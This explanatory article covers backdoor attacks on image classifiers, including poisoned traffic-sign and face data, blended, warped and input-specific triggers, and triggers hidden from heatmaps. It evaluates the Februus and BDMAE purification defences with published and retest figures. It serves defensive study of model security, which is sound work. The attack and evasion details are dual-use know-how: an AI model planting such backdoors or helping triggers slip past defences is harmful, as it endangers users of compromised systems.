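# Defending image models against backdoor triggers: cleaning the input or repairing the model

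## Backdoored image models and the two places to defend them

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit sign". A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into the network. On ordinary pictures, a backdoored network works as its owner expects. When a picture carries the trigger, a pattern or alteration the attacker chose in advance, the network returns the target class, the label the attacker wants. Researchers first demonstrated the attack in 2017. Defences that start from a finished network act either on the picture before it reaches the network or on the network itself.

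### How a sticker becomes a rule

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They used a traffic-sign detector of the sort a self-driving car might use, with three classes of American sign (stop, speed limit and warning). To poison its training data, they copied pictures of stop signs, pasted an image about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto each copy, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the detector on the original and altered pictures together.

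The attack works without any change to the training procedure. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its total error over all the labelled examples, including the poisoned ones. To get both clean and poisoned examples right, the network has to learn what a stop sign looks like and also that a stop sign with a yellow square on it should be labelled "speed limit". In the last convolutional layer of their backdoored detectors, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the picture.

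The detector trained on the yellow square labelled 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. For the bomb the figure was 94.2%, and for the flower 93.7%. On clean pictures the yellow-square detector averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and the flower version did slightly better than the honest one. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

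The victim is a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a finished one. A sensible customer tests the network on their own pictures and accepts it if it is accurate enough, but none of those pictures carries the sticker, so the backdoored network passes. Adapting a downloaded network to a new job does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector of American traffic signs on clean pictures of Swedish ones, and the retrained network scored 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on triggered ones.

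Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this arrangement full control because the attacker trains the model. Under partial control, the attacker can only slip pictures into a training set that somebody else will use, but this can be enough to plant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisoned pictures to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the network or the rest of the data, yet the trained network identified more than 90% of faces with the trigger as the person the attacker had chosen.

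A defender may suspect that a finished network has a backdoor without knowing whether it does, what the trigger looks like or which class the trigger makes the network predict. Discarding the network is sometimes the right answer. But Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* that the user may have nobody else to train a replacement, or may have only the infected network and some validation images, with no training data for retraining from scratch.

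### The stamping formula, and triggers that do not fit it

Wang and colleagues write the act of adding a trigger as a formula:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

Here x is the clean picture, d is the trigger pattern and x′ is the triggered picture. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, the same for all three colour channels, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern leaves the original pixel unchanged where m is 0 and replaces it completely where m is 1.

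*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the classic attack with a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the lower right corner. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask is 1 at the square's nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015. White is 255 on the usual brightness scale, so a pixel in the square that had the value 90 becomes (1 − 1) · 90 + 1 · 255 = 255. A pixel with the value 90 anywhere else stays at (1 − 0) · 90 + 0 · d = 90. The trigger covers nine of the 1,024 pixels, or just under 0.9% of the picture.

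This is a patch trigger, so it occupies a particular part of the image. A defender who can work out which pixels belong to it (localisation) can delete them and fill the hole with plausible content (inpainting), losing only one small corner of the original image. This defence depends on finding the right nine pixels.

A trigger can also be a second picture blended faintly over the whole image. Chen and colleagues did this with a cartoon of Hello Kitty. Their blending rule is the stamping formula with m set to the same fraction at every position. With m at 0.2, a pixel of 90 under a pattern pixel of 200 becomes 0.8 · 90 + 0.2 · 200 = 112. The change is modest, but it can affect all 1,024 pixels, so a defender can't cut out the affected region without removing the whole image. Chen and colleagues suggest using a faint blend in the training data, where a person might look, and a stronger one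 during the attack, because success rose with the blend ratio.

A warp is even harder to describe as a stamp. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a coarse grid of 4 by 4 points over the picture, gives each point a small random displacement, and smooths these into a displacement for every pixel. It creates this warping field once and applies it to every poisoned picture. The attack adds no outside content, since every value in the warped picture comes from neighbouring pixels of the original. The warp fits the formula if m is 1 everywhere and d is the warped picture, but d then changes with every x and is no longer a fixed pattern.

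In Nguyen and Tran's first attempts, the network learned pixel-level artefacts of the resampling instead of the warp, which made the backdoor easy to detect. They fixed this by adding correctly labelled training pictures with other, randomly altered warps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, the finished attack worked on 99.55% of warped pictures, while the network classified 94.15% of clean ones correctly. Human inspectors missed 38.6% of the warped pictures, compared with 8.7% of those carrying a patch.

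Blends and warps are whole-image triggers, but the attacker still uses one pattern, or one warping field, for every picture. An input-specific trigger changes with each picture. Li and colleagues trained an encoder network to hide a short string of text in a picture as faint noise. The noise covers the whole image and depends on its content, so no two pictures carry the same trigger. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) keeps the stamping formula but uses a generator network to compute the pattern from each x. Nguyen and Tran also trained the classifier to ignore a pattern made for another picture. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.32% of the time with the matching pattern. When the pattern was made for a different picture, the classifier still gave the right answer 88.16% of the time.

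That last result matters for any defender who hopes to recover a single trigger from the network. In an input-specific attack, the attacker does not stamp the same d on every image, although some other pattern may set off the same backdoor.

These attacks are old for this field, but they are still the usual tests for defences. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tests its defence against random patches of 2 by 2 pixels on 32 by 32 pictures, blends at 10% and 20% strength, and WaNet.

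### What to measure

Attack success rate (ASR), which a defender wants to keep low, is the share of triggered pictures that the network assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues compute it on triggered pictures from every class except the target, since pictures already in that class would inflate the figure. A network without a backdoor also sometimes mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, so a low, nonzero ASR does not prove that a backdoor has survived.

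ASR alone is nearly useless as a measure of a defence. Suppose a defence replaces every input image with a plain grey square. A network with ten equally common classes will then give the same answer every time, say "frog". If the attacker's target was "aeroplane", ASR is zero, which is a perfect score, but the network now classifies only 10% of clean images correctly.

The trick shows up in clean accuracy, the share of untriggered pictures that the network classifies correctly with the defence in place. Here it is 10%, because the network gets only the frogs right. Real defences face a milder version of the same trade-off. According to *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024), perturbing the input lowers the attack success rate but also lowers accuracy on benign pictures.

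A third measure, recovered accuracy, is also necessary. It is the share of triggered pictures that receive their true class after the defence. Suppose a defence leaves clean pictures alone but smears most of the sign whenever it detects a sticker. Out of 100 stickered stop signs, the network now labels 2 as speed limits, 30 as stop signs and 68 as warnings. ASR is 2% and clean accuracy is unchanged, but recovered accuracy is only 30%, since the car fails to recognise 70 of the 100 stop signs. Some papers call this measure poison accuracy, which is confusing because higher is better. For the grey square it is about 11%, because the triggered test pictures come from nine classes, one of which is frogs.

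### Cleaning the picture or repairing the network

Purification, the first family of defences, leaves the network unchanged and alters pictures before they reach it, to disable any trigger while keeping the content recognisable. The defender usually cannot tell which pictures carry triggers, so many of these defences process every picture and degrade the clean ones too. This processing must continue for as long as the system runs, which is awkward in a moving car, where pictures must be analysed quickly. The backdoor also remains in the network, so a trigger that survives the cleaning works as well as before.

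The second family of defences changes the network. In trigger inversion, the defender uses the network to reconstruct a pattern that activates the backdoor. In unlearning, the defender stamps such a pattern onto clean pictures, keeps their true labels and trains the network further, so that the pattern loses its effect. Neural Cleanse is the early template for this approach. The defender repairs the network once, and classifying each picture afterwards takes no more computation than before. However, the defender needs more to start with. Wang and colleagues assume access to the trained network, a set of correctly labelled pictures and enough computing power to test and modify the network.

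The two families generally differ in the access they need. A defender with white-box access can read the model's weights and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if a weight or a pixel changed, while a defender with black-box access sees only the predictions. Unlearning has to be white-box because it rewrites the weights. Purification can be black-box, so it may be the only option for a customer who rents a classifier over the internet. But Februus, which cleans pictures by removing a suspicious region, needs white-box access because it finds that region with a heatmap computed from inside the network. Yu and colleagues assume no access to the weights or the training data and no knowledge of which pictures are clean, but they rely on a separate image-tagging network that the attacker has not tampered with.

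Both families of defense try to produce the right answer, while detectors only raise an alarm. STRIP, a detector that Guo and colleagues describe, blends the incoming picture with a series of clean ones and measures how much the network's predictions vary. A strong trigger survives the blending and keeps producing the target class, so STRIP treats a picture as triggered and refuses it if the predictions are suspiciously steady. STRIP can work with as few as 100 clean pictures, but it takes more than six times as long as the original classification.

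Rejecting a suspicious image is enough for some applications but not others. If a face-recognition lock rejects a photograph, the door stays shut, which is roughly what its owner wants. A car that rejects its image of a stop sign still has to decide whether to stop. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism of detectors in general, because they leave the trigger in the image and later steps can't use the image. In their survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) distinguish detection, which classifies a query as poisoned or clean, from what they call robust prediction, which has to return the correct label.

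Input pre-processing against backdoors dates from *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017), which put an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, in front of a backdoored classifier of handwritten digits. It is also an early comparison of this approach with a detector and retraining, all tried on the same task. The trigger was unusual, a digit 4 in a printed font.

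The detector caught 99.8% of the triggers but also rejected 12.2% of legitimate digits. Retraining on 12,000 clean, labelled digits cut the attack success rate from 99.2% to 5.9% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points, but it required the defender to be able to change the model's weights. The autoencoder, trained on clean digits without labels, treated the classifier as a black box. It disabled 90.2% of the triggers and lowered clean accuracy by 2.36 points to 95.41%. The 90.2% counts all triggers that stopped working, whether or not the classifier then identified the digit correctly. Liu and colleagues report that some of the rebuilt images were so distorted that a person could not tell which digit they showed. Wang and colleagues later objected that these defences took a lot of computation and had been evaluated only on handwritten digits.

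## Februus: removing the region a heatmap points to

The autoencoder in *Neural Trojans* rebuilt every pixel of every digit, whereas a defence that locates the trigger can leave the rest of the picture unchanged. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) places a system in front of a classifier that may have a backdoor and uses the classifier itself to find the trigger. For every picture, the system computes a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, covers the hottest region with a grey box, fills the box with plausible content and gives the result to the classifier.

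### From heatmap to grey box

The heatmap comes from Grad-CAM, a general tool for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. A convolutional network slides small filters over a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and gives each one a weight:

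αᵢ = (1/Z) · Σₖₗ ∂y/∂aᵢ(k,l)

Here y is the network's raw score for the class it predicted, aᵢ(k,l) is the value of feature map i at grid position (k,l), and Z is the number of positions. The derivative measures how much the score would rise if that one value rose slightly, and the weight is the average over all positions. A second formula adds up the weighted maps to give the heat H at each position:

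H(k,l) = max(0, Σᵢ αᵢ · aᵢ(k,l))

Taking the maximum with zero discards positions that lower the score. Februus then rescales the heat to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a backdoored network labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit", and its last layer has only two feature maps, the first responding to yellow stickers and the second to the letters STOP. The sticker raises the speed-limit score, so the first map gets a positive weight of, say, 0.9. The lettering lowers the score, so the second map gets a weight of −0.4. In the middle of the sticker, the maps have values of 5 and 1, so the heat is 0.9 · 5 − 0.4 · 1 = 4.1. At the sticker's edge, the values are 3 and 2, which gives 1.9. On the letters, they are 0 and 5, which gives −2, and the formula sets this to 0. After rescaling, the three places have heats of 1, 0.46 and 0.

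Februus removes the positions where the heatmap exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.4 removes the middle and edge of the sticker, while 0.7 leaves the edge.

Because of the rescaling, the hottest point always scores 1, so some region passes the threshold even when there is no trigger. On a clean stop sign, the hottest region is probably the word STOP, because the lettering raises the score for the network's prediction, "stop".

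Doan and colleagues choose the threshold once for each task, before deployment. They run Februus on clean, labelled test pictures that the defender has held back, and pick the setting that removes the largest region while lowering accuracy by less than 2%. The chosen threshold was 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and for faces, 0.8 for German traffic signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones. Because the defender has no triggered pictures to try, this procedure can't check whether the removed region covers the whole trigger.

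### Filling the hole

Leaving the grey box can reduce the classifier's accuracy by as much as 10%, so Februus uses a generative adversarial network to fill it in. A generator network fills in the missing region, a discriminator network learns to tell the filled-in images from real ones, and each improves by training against the other.

Februus has two discriminators. The global one receives the whole picture and can catch a filling that does not fit its surroundings. The local one receives only the filled region, which makes it harder for the generator to get away with a blur. The generator learns by minimising

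L = ‖M · (G(x) − x)‖ − γ · (D_global + D_local)

M is 1 inside the hole and 0 outside it, x is the original picture and G(x) is the filled one. The two D terms are the discriminators' scores for the filling, which are higher when it looks more realistic. The first term penalises differences from the original pixels, and γ sets the weight given to realism.

For training, Doan and colleagues cut holes of random size at random places in ordinary pictures, because a trigger could be anywhere. They know what each hole covered, so they need no labels. This is an advantage over retraining the classifier, since unlabelled pictures are easy to get.

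### Near-perfect scores in the original tests

Doan and colleagues trained backdoored networks for four tasks, each with a patch trigger that someone could plausibly place in a real scene. On CIFAR-10, a flower of 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the picture, made the network classify the image as a horse. The triggers on traffic signs were a Post-it note or a flower sticker. The face photographs came from VGGFace2, and their triggers included a small flag on the shirt and a facial tattoo.

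| Task | ASR, before and after | Recovered accuracy | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.25% | 90.08% | 90.79% → 90.18% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% → 0.00% | 96.64% | 96.78% → 95.13% |
| Belgian traffic signs (BTSR) | 100% → 0.12% | 96.98% | 97.04% → 95.60% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 100% → 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% → 91.79% |

These results are excellent, and accuracy also recovered, so the low ASR does not come from ruining the pictures. Februus was also fast, adding about 6 milliseconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 30 milliseconds on faces with a desktop graphics card. SentiNet, an earlier detector that also relied on Grad-CAM, took 23.3 seconds.

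In the table, the classifier did slightly better on triggered pictures than on clean ones for both sets of traffic signs, probably because a sticker draws the heat away from the sign. Without a sticker, the heat falls on the sign itself, and the generator has to repaint details the classifier needs.

Doan and colleagues then tested Februus against more difficult attacks. It kept ASR below 0.4% against two triggers for the same target, several triggers with different targets, and a trigger split into two pieces. Enlarging the Post-it note lowered accuracy more than it raised ASR. With the note covering a quarter of the picture, ASR was 1.93%, but accuracy had fallen to 80.61% because the generator had to fill in so much of the image.

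Februus did worst against a backdoor that works only on some source classes. The researchers trained a face-recognition network so that the trigger would work for 50 of its 170 people and have no effect on the others, though it still reached an ASR of up to 17.7% on those others. On the 50 chosen people, Februus cut ASR from 97.95% to 15.24%, with a recovered accuracy of 83.61%. A lower threshold would have reduced ASR further but also lowered accuracy. The network needs both the trigger and the right face to produce the attacker's answer, so the heatmap may well highlight part of the face too.

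### What the heatmap has to get right

Februus assumes that the pixels that most influence the prediction are the trigger, and that they form a compact region. There is a good argument for this with a patch trigger, because a sticker that overrides everything else in the picture must have a very large effect on the score, and Grad-CAM measures effects on the score. Doan and colleagues present this as turning the attack's strength into a weakness.

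Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested the assumption directly. They built 36 backdoored networks, stamped square triggers and other patches on ImageNet photographs, and compared the true position of each trigger with the region that Grad-CAM and six other methods highlighted. They then restored the original pixels inside a box drawn around the highlighted region. This amounts to Februus with a perfect inpainter, so any remaining failure comes from the heatmap.

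The result depended heavily on the network. With a 40-by-40-pixel trigger in the corner, restoring Grad-CAM's box gave the right label for every test picture on ResNet-50, but for only 13% on VGG-16 and 63% on AlexNet (all three are standard convolutional networks). On ResNet-50, the highlighted region generally covered the whole trigger. On the other two, it covered only a small area inside the trigger, and the trigger pixels outside that area could still activate the backdoor.

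A mask can therefore be too big or too small, and a simple overlap score does not distinguish the two errors. Lin and colleagues divided the area shared by the box and the trigger by the total area they covered together. The score was 0.16 for a 20 by 20 corner trigger on ResNet-50 and 0.17 for the 40 by 40 one on VGG-16, but restoring the box recovered 100% of pictures in the first case and 13% in the second. The ResNet-50 box was much too big but included the trigger, while the VGG-16 box was too small and missed most of it.

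The oversized box did no harm in this experiment because Lin and colleagues could restore the original pixels, whereas Februus has to generate replacements. If the box covers a patch of sky, generated sky will do, but if it covers the face the network is supposed to recognise, the generated face may look like someone else's. The mask therefore has to cover the trigger to stop the attack without removing the object, since that can cause a wrong answer even when no attacker is involved.

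Other studies report mixed results on how well heatmaps find triggers. In medical images, *Explainability Matters* (2021) found that a trigger visibly changed the Grad-CAM map, and that a map from a middle layer located the trigger more finely than one from the last layer, the layer Februus uses. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) found that heatmaps sharply highlighted the trigger patch in vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small tiles, but not in convolutional networks. That comparison is a little unfair because it used different heatmap methods for the two kinds of network. In *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), the heat around patch triggers in Grad-CAM maps was sometimes concentrated and sometimes dispersed, and it returned to the traffic sign or other object once the trigger was gone.

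Whole-image triggers violate the second half of the assumption because they have no compact region to find. *HaS-Nets* (2020) argued that an invisible trigger spread across the picture would make the heatmap cover much of the picture, leaving the generator too little to work from. According to the paper, no published attack known at the time had beaten Februus.

### What happened on other networks

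In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared Februus with their own defence, BDMAE, which searches for the trigger with a masked autoencoder. They replaced Grad-CAM with two later versions, XGradCAM and Grad-CAM++, to make Februus work on more complex networks. They also tried three thresholds for each attack and reported the one with the best combined clean and recovered accuracy. This favoured Februus, since a real defender has no triggered pictures to choose a threshold with.

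On CIFAR-10 with the small network that Doan and colleagues had used, Februus still did well, with recovered accuracy of 90.0% or 91.2% depending on the heatmap. On VGG-16, recovered accuracy dropped to 45.7% with XGradCAM and 77.5% with Grad-CAM++. The closest test to a replication is perhaps the one on faces with VGG-16, in which Sun and colleagues used the inpainting model that Doan and colleagues had released. In the original test, the attack success rate was zero and clean accuracy barely changed. In the retest, the attack success rate was at least 16% and clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to about 81%. This suggests that the original result was fragile, but it does not show that the result was wrong, because the triggers and heatmaps were different.

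The threshold results show both masking errors. Sun and colleagues put a white square of 2 by 2 pixels on German traffic signs. The network classified clean signs with 98.5% accuracy. With Grad-CAM++ and a threshold of 0.6, Februus removed the trigger reliably, and ASR was 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 45.0% because the mask also removed signs. With a threshold of 0.8, clean accuracy rose to 83.6%, but the mask often missed the trigger, and ASR was 77.3%. At 0.7, both errors were common, with clean accuracy at 65.5% and ASR at 18.4%.

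None of these three settings meets the original rule of losing less than 2% of accuracy. A defender who followed the rule would need a setting above 0.8, which would shrink the mask further and presumably miss even more triggers.

At the 0.6 setting, the network classified 91.5% of triggered signs correctly, twice the figure for clean ones. The same reversal occurred with faces on ResNet-50, where Februus with XGradCAM identified 89.5% of people in triggered photographs and 65.5% in clean ones. These gaps are much larger than the small difference in the original traffic-sign results. Because it works better on triggered pictures than on clean ones, Februus is an odd choice for a system where most pictures are clean.

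### Triggers without a place

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, tested Februus on a wider range of triggers. Their paper introduces BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a trigger and uses it both to clean inputs and to repair the model, so they too were testing a competitor to their own method. They used ResNet-18 for all tests and the default Februus settings on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The third dataset consisted of 100 ImageNet classes, and Doan and colleagues had never tuned Februus for it.

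The patches were 2 by 2 pixels on the small pictures and 32 by 32 on ImageNet. The blended trigger was random noise at 10% strength. The warps followed WaNet, and the input-specific triggers followed the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran. The last attack, BppAttack, reduces the number of colour levels across the whole picture. Every attack had an ASR above 97% without a defence. Each cell below gives clean accuracy before and after Februus, followed by the remaining ASR.

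| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.82% → 90.14%; ASR 2.22% | 97.14% → 65.27%; ASR 0.04% | 73.23% → 34.03%; ASR 2.83% |
| Blended noise | 93.08% → 82.92%; ASR 5.04% | 96.64% → 79.07%; ASR 0.47% | 72.38% → 33.01%; ASR 66.23% |
| Warp | 94.53% → 69.36%; ASR 49.55% | 97.87% → 28.05%; ASR 32.33% | 74.44% → 33.88%; ASR 32.64% |
| Input-specific | 94.07% → 66.45%; ASR 32.40% | 97.22% → 30.28%; ASR 36.89% | 73.76% → 33.25%; ASR 54.70% |
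| Reduced colours | 93.88% → 91.31%; ASR 0.03% | 97.66% → 85.40%; ASR 0.06% | 63.33% → 41.93%; ASR 92.06% |

The CIFAR-10 patch result agrees with the original paper. With warps, however, the classifier still assigned about half of the pictures to the attacker's class after Februus was applied, and its clean accuracy fell by 25 points. Painting over one region leaves the warp everywhere else. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to unnecessary assumptions that Februus makes about the trigger, and say the failures are worst when triggers are large or specific to each picture.

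On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from about 73% to 34% even when the backdoor used an ordinary patch. Clean images contain no trigger, so Februus was removing features that the network used to recognise them, and the inpainting did not restore those features. Februus removed the patch easily (ASR was 2.83%), but a low ASR is of little use when the classifier gets about two-thirds of clean images wrong.

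Februus sometimes worked against triggers that have no particular location. On CIFAR-10, it reduced ASR to 5.04% for blended noise and almost to zero for reduced colours. On German signs, ASR was below 0.5% for both, though clean accuracy fell by 12 to 18 points. The low ASR counts against the prediction in *HaS-Nets* that region removal would be useless against invisible triggers. These backdoors may need most of the pattern to be intact, so that repainting any sizeable part of a small picture breaks them without Februus having to locate anything. On ImageNet, ASR for the same two triggers was still 66.23% and 92.06%, so a defender could hardly rely on Februus against them.

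The table also lacks recovered accuracy, which Xu and colleagues did not report. Sun and colleagues measured it for the input-specific attack on CIFAR-10 and found that only 55.8% of triggered pictures received their true class after Februus with Grad-CAM++. The ASR in that test was 35.9%, close to the 32.40% that Xu and colleagues found.

Doan and colleagues moved their patch triggers to different positions and found that Grad-CAM still highlighted them. But an attacker can train a model so that its heatmap does not show the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the attack success rate of such models stayed at 100% after Februus processed the inputs.

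The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still credits Februus with removing many patch triggers. It recommends such defences as a quick first layer, followed by other mitigation and closer inspection of any model that looks suspicious.

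## BDMAE: searching for the trigger with a masked autoencoder

Sun and colleagues first posted BDMAE (Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder) in 2023. It needs only the label that the classifier returns, whereas Februus needs the network's gradients. BDMAE hides parts of a picture, fills them in with a separate image model and passes the result to the classifier. If the label changes, the hidden parts may have contained the trigger. BDMAE repeats this with many masks, works out which parts are most suspicious and repaints them. The defender needs no clean pictures and doesn't have to know whether the classifier has a backdoor.

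### Rebuilding a picture from a quarter of its patches

The image model is a masked autoencoder, which *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced as a way to train image networks without labels. The model divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of square patches and removes 75% of the 196 patches at random. An encoder network processes the 49 patches that remain. A smaller decoder network takes the encoder's output, plus a placeholder for each missing patch, and predicts the missing pixels. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels of the missing patches.

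Most of the picture is removed so that the network has to infer the object. If only a few patches were missing, it could fill each one by extending the colours and lines around it, without learning what a dog or a church looks like. The patches it generates are often plausible but different from the original.

Kaiming He and colleagues wanted the encoder for other tasks and discarded the decoder after training. Sun and colleagues keep both the encoder and the decoder, using the released ImageNet-trained model unchanged. The content of a picture usually survives the loss of 75% of its patches, so BDMAE can hide large areas without changing the correct label. The decoder is unlikely to restore a hidden sticker, because the sticker is unrelated to the rest of the scene.

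BDMAE enlarges small pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and shrinks the restorations afterwards. Each patch covers about 2.3 by 2.3 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, so a 2-by-2-pixel trigger touches at most four patches. BDMAE puts the original pixels back outside the hidden patches.

### Scoring each patch

BDMAE restores each picture 25 times, in five rounds of five random masks. It uses the restorations to give every patch an image score and a label score.

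The image score measures how badly the autoencoder predicts a patch. In each round, BDMAE assembles a picture x̃ entirely from generated content, taking each patch from the restorations whose masks hid it. It then compares x̃ with the original x using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small neighbourhoods. SSIM is 1 for identical neighbourhoods and 0 for unrelated ones. The score is the average over the five rounds:

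S_image = (1/5) · Σₒ (1 − SSIM(x, x̃ₒ))

The autoencoder should reconstruct a patch of plain road sign almost unchanged, giving a score near 0, but reconstruct a patch with a sticker without the sticker, giving a higher score.

The label score measures how often hiding a patch goes together with a change of label:

S_label = (1/25) · Σᵢ mᵢ · [yᵢ ≠ y]

Here y is the classifier's label for the original picture, and yᵢ is its label for restoration i. The value mᵢ is 1 if mask i hides the patch and 0 otherwise. The bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree.

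Suppose the trigger fits inside one patch, and the classifier gives the true label whenever a mask hides that patch. About 19 of the 25 masks hide it, so its score is 19/25, or 0.76. A harmless patch on the other side of the picture also gets credit whenever a mask hides both patches. About 14 masks do, so its score is 0.56, only 0.20 below the trigger patch's.

Larger triggers weaken the label score. If a trigger covers nine patches and any one of them can activate the backdoor, the label changes only when a mask hides all nine. Each mask has about a 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, chance of doing so, which is roughly two masks out of 25. Sun and colleagues found that the label score alone did worse as triggers grew. The image score does not depend on the classifier and works better on large or complicated triggers, so BDMAE uses both.

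### Refining the scores and repainting

Both scores are noisy, and BDMAE sharpens them by assuming that a trigger is usually one continuous pattern. It takes the highest-scoring patches as candidates and builds a region out of half of them, starting from the top one. Patches with high scores are more likely to join the region, and a patch that touches it gets a bonus of 0.5. A random factor makes the region different each time. BDMAE restores the region, gets a new label from the classifier and updates the scores:

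S ← S ± 0.05 · (m − m̄)

The mask m is 1 on the region, and m̄ is 1 on the remaining candidates. The sign is plus if the label changed and minus if it did not. A changed label therefore raises the region's scores by 0.05 and lowers those of the other candidates by the same amount. BDMAE makes this update ten times for each score. A patch whose score rises every time gains 0.5, much more than the 0.2 gap in the example above.

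BDMAE then averages the two scores. For each of five thresholds from 0.6 to 0.4, it restores the patches that score above the threshold, then blends the five restorations into the final picture. If more than a quarter of the patches exceed the lowest threshold, it raises all the thresholds until no more than a quarter do, on the reasoning that a trigger should not dominate the picture, so at least three quarters of every picture stays unchanged.

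BDMAE runs the classifier 47 times per picture: once on the original, 25 times for the random masks, 20 times for the refinements and once for the final answer. Yu and colleagues measured 0.21 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card, whereas Februus added 6 to 30 milliseconds. If the classifier is rented, the provider might also charge for every run.

### The original tests

Sun and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures for each backdoored network. The triggers were coloured or white squares of one to three pixels a side, plus icons of 15 by 15 pixels on the larger pictures. The researchers repeated each test 14 times on small pictures and six times on large ones, with different target classes or starting weights. They used the same BDMAE settings throughout, so they did not tune the defence to the attack. These are the averages for the larger of their two autoencoders:

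| Pictures | Clean accuracy, before and after | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 92.7% | 91.1% |
| German traffic signs | 98.5% → 98.4% | 96.0% |
| Faces (VGGFace2) | 95.5% → 92.9% | 91.8% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5% → 83.9% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0% → 72.6% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3% → 69.5% | 73.9% |

Without a defence, average ASR was 89% or higher on every dataset. BDMAE cut it to 2.2% on faces and 3.9% on ten ImageNet classes. Its results also depended less on the type of network than those of Februus. On faces with VGG-16, ASR was 4.5% with BDMAE and at least 16% with Februus, and BDMAE's clean accuracy was about four points higher.

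On 100 ImageNet classes, BDMAE lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points, and by 23 points with the smaller autoencoder, so the claim in Sun and colleagues' introduction that it purifies backdoored pictures "without compromising clean images" is fair only for the small pictures. Accuracy fell just as much for a network with no backdoor, from 82.7% to 69.8%, so using BDMAE on a clean classifier would reduce its accuracy with no benefit.

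The image score seems to be responsible. On large images, SSIM compares fine detail and background that the autoencoder does not reproduce exactly, so clean patches get high scores too. With an icon as the trigger and 100 classes, the label score alone gave a clean accuracy of 73.2% and a recovered accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 69.4% and 71.4% for the full method.

Sun and colleagues also tested BDMAE on harder attacks. Against input-specific triggers, in this case irregular coloured curves or shapes, it reduced ASR from 98.4% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.7% to 27.4% on traffic signs. These triggers often consist of several fragments, and removing one can be enough to stop the attack. In one picture of a dog, BDMAE repainted a red line but left a blue one, and the classifier still recognised the dog.

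The trigger in their "blended" attack was a faint square of noise, 15 by 15 pixels, in the lower right corner. It is hard to see but is still a patch trigger. The original tests contain no whole-image trigger, which Sun and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Retests with whole-image triggers

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, ran BDMAE against a wider set of attacks while evaluating a defence of their own. Yu and colleagues did the same in October 2026 for SemPurify, which rewrites whole pictures. Both teams were testing a competitor, but their results on CIFAR-10 agree about where BDMAE works:

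| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | ASR, 2025 retest | ASR, 2026 retest | Recovered accuracy, 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.18% | 0.66% | 86.17% |
| Patch trained to survive physical changes | 3.76% | 16.14% | 77.92% |
| Cartoon blended at 10% | 84.80% | 97.00% | 2.80% |
| Noise blended at 20% | not tested | 30.51% | 30.11% |
| Warp | 99.92% | 57.27% | 32.58% |
| Rotation of the whole picture | 100% | not tested | not tested |

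BDMAE removed ordinary patches about as well as Sun and colleagues reported. It was close to useless against the Hello Kitty cartoon in both retests. It did better against noise when judged by ASR alone, but at least 39% of the noisy pictures received a label that was neither the attacker's nor the correct one.

In the 2026 retest, ASR averaged 40.32% on CIFAR-10, 26.23% on German traffic signs and 35.66% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. ASR varied widely by trigger within these averages. On traffic signs, it was 0.30% for the patch and 98.20% for the cartoon.

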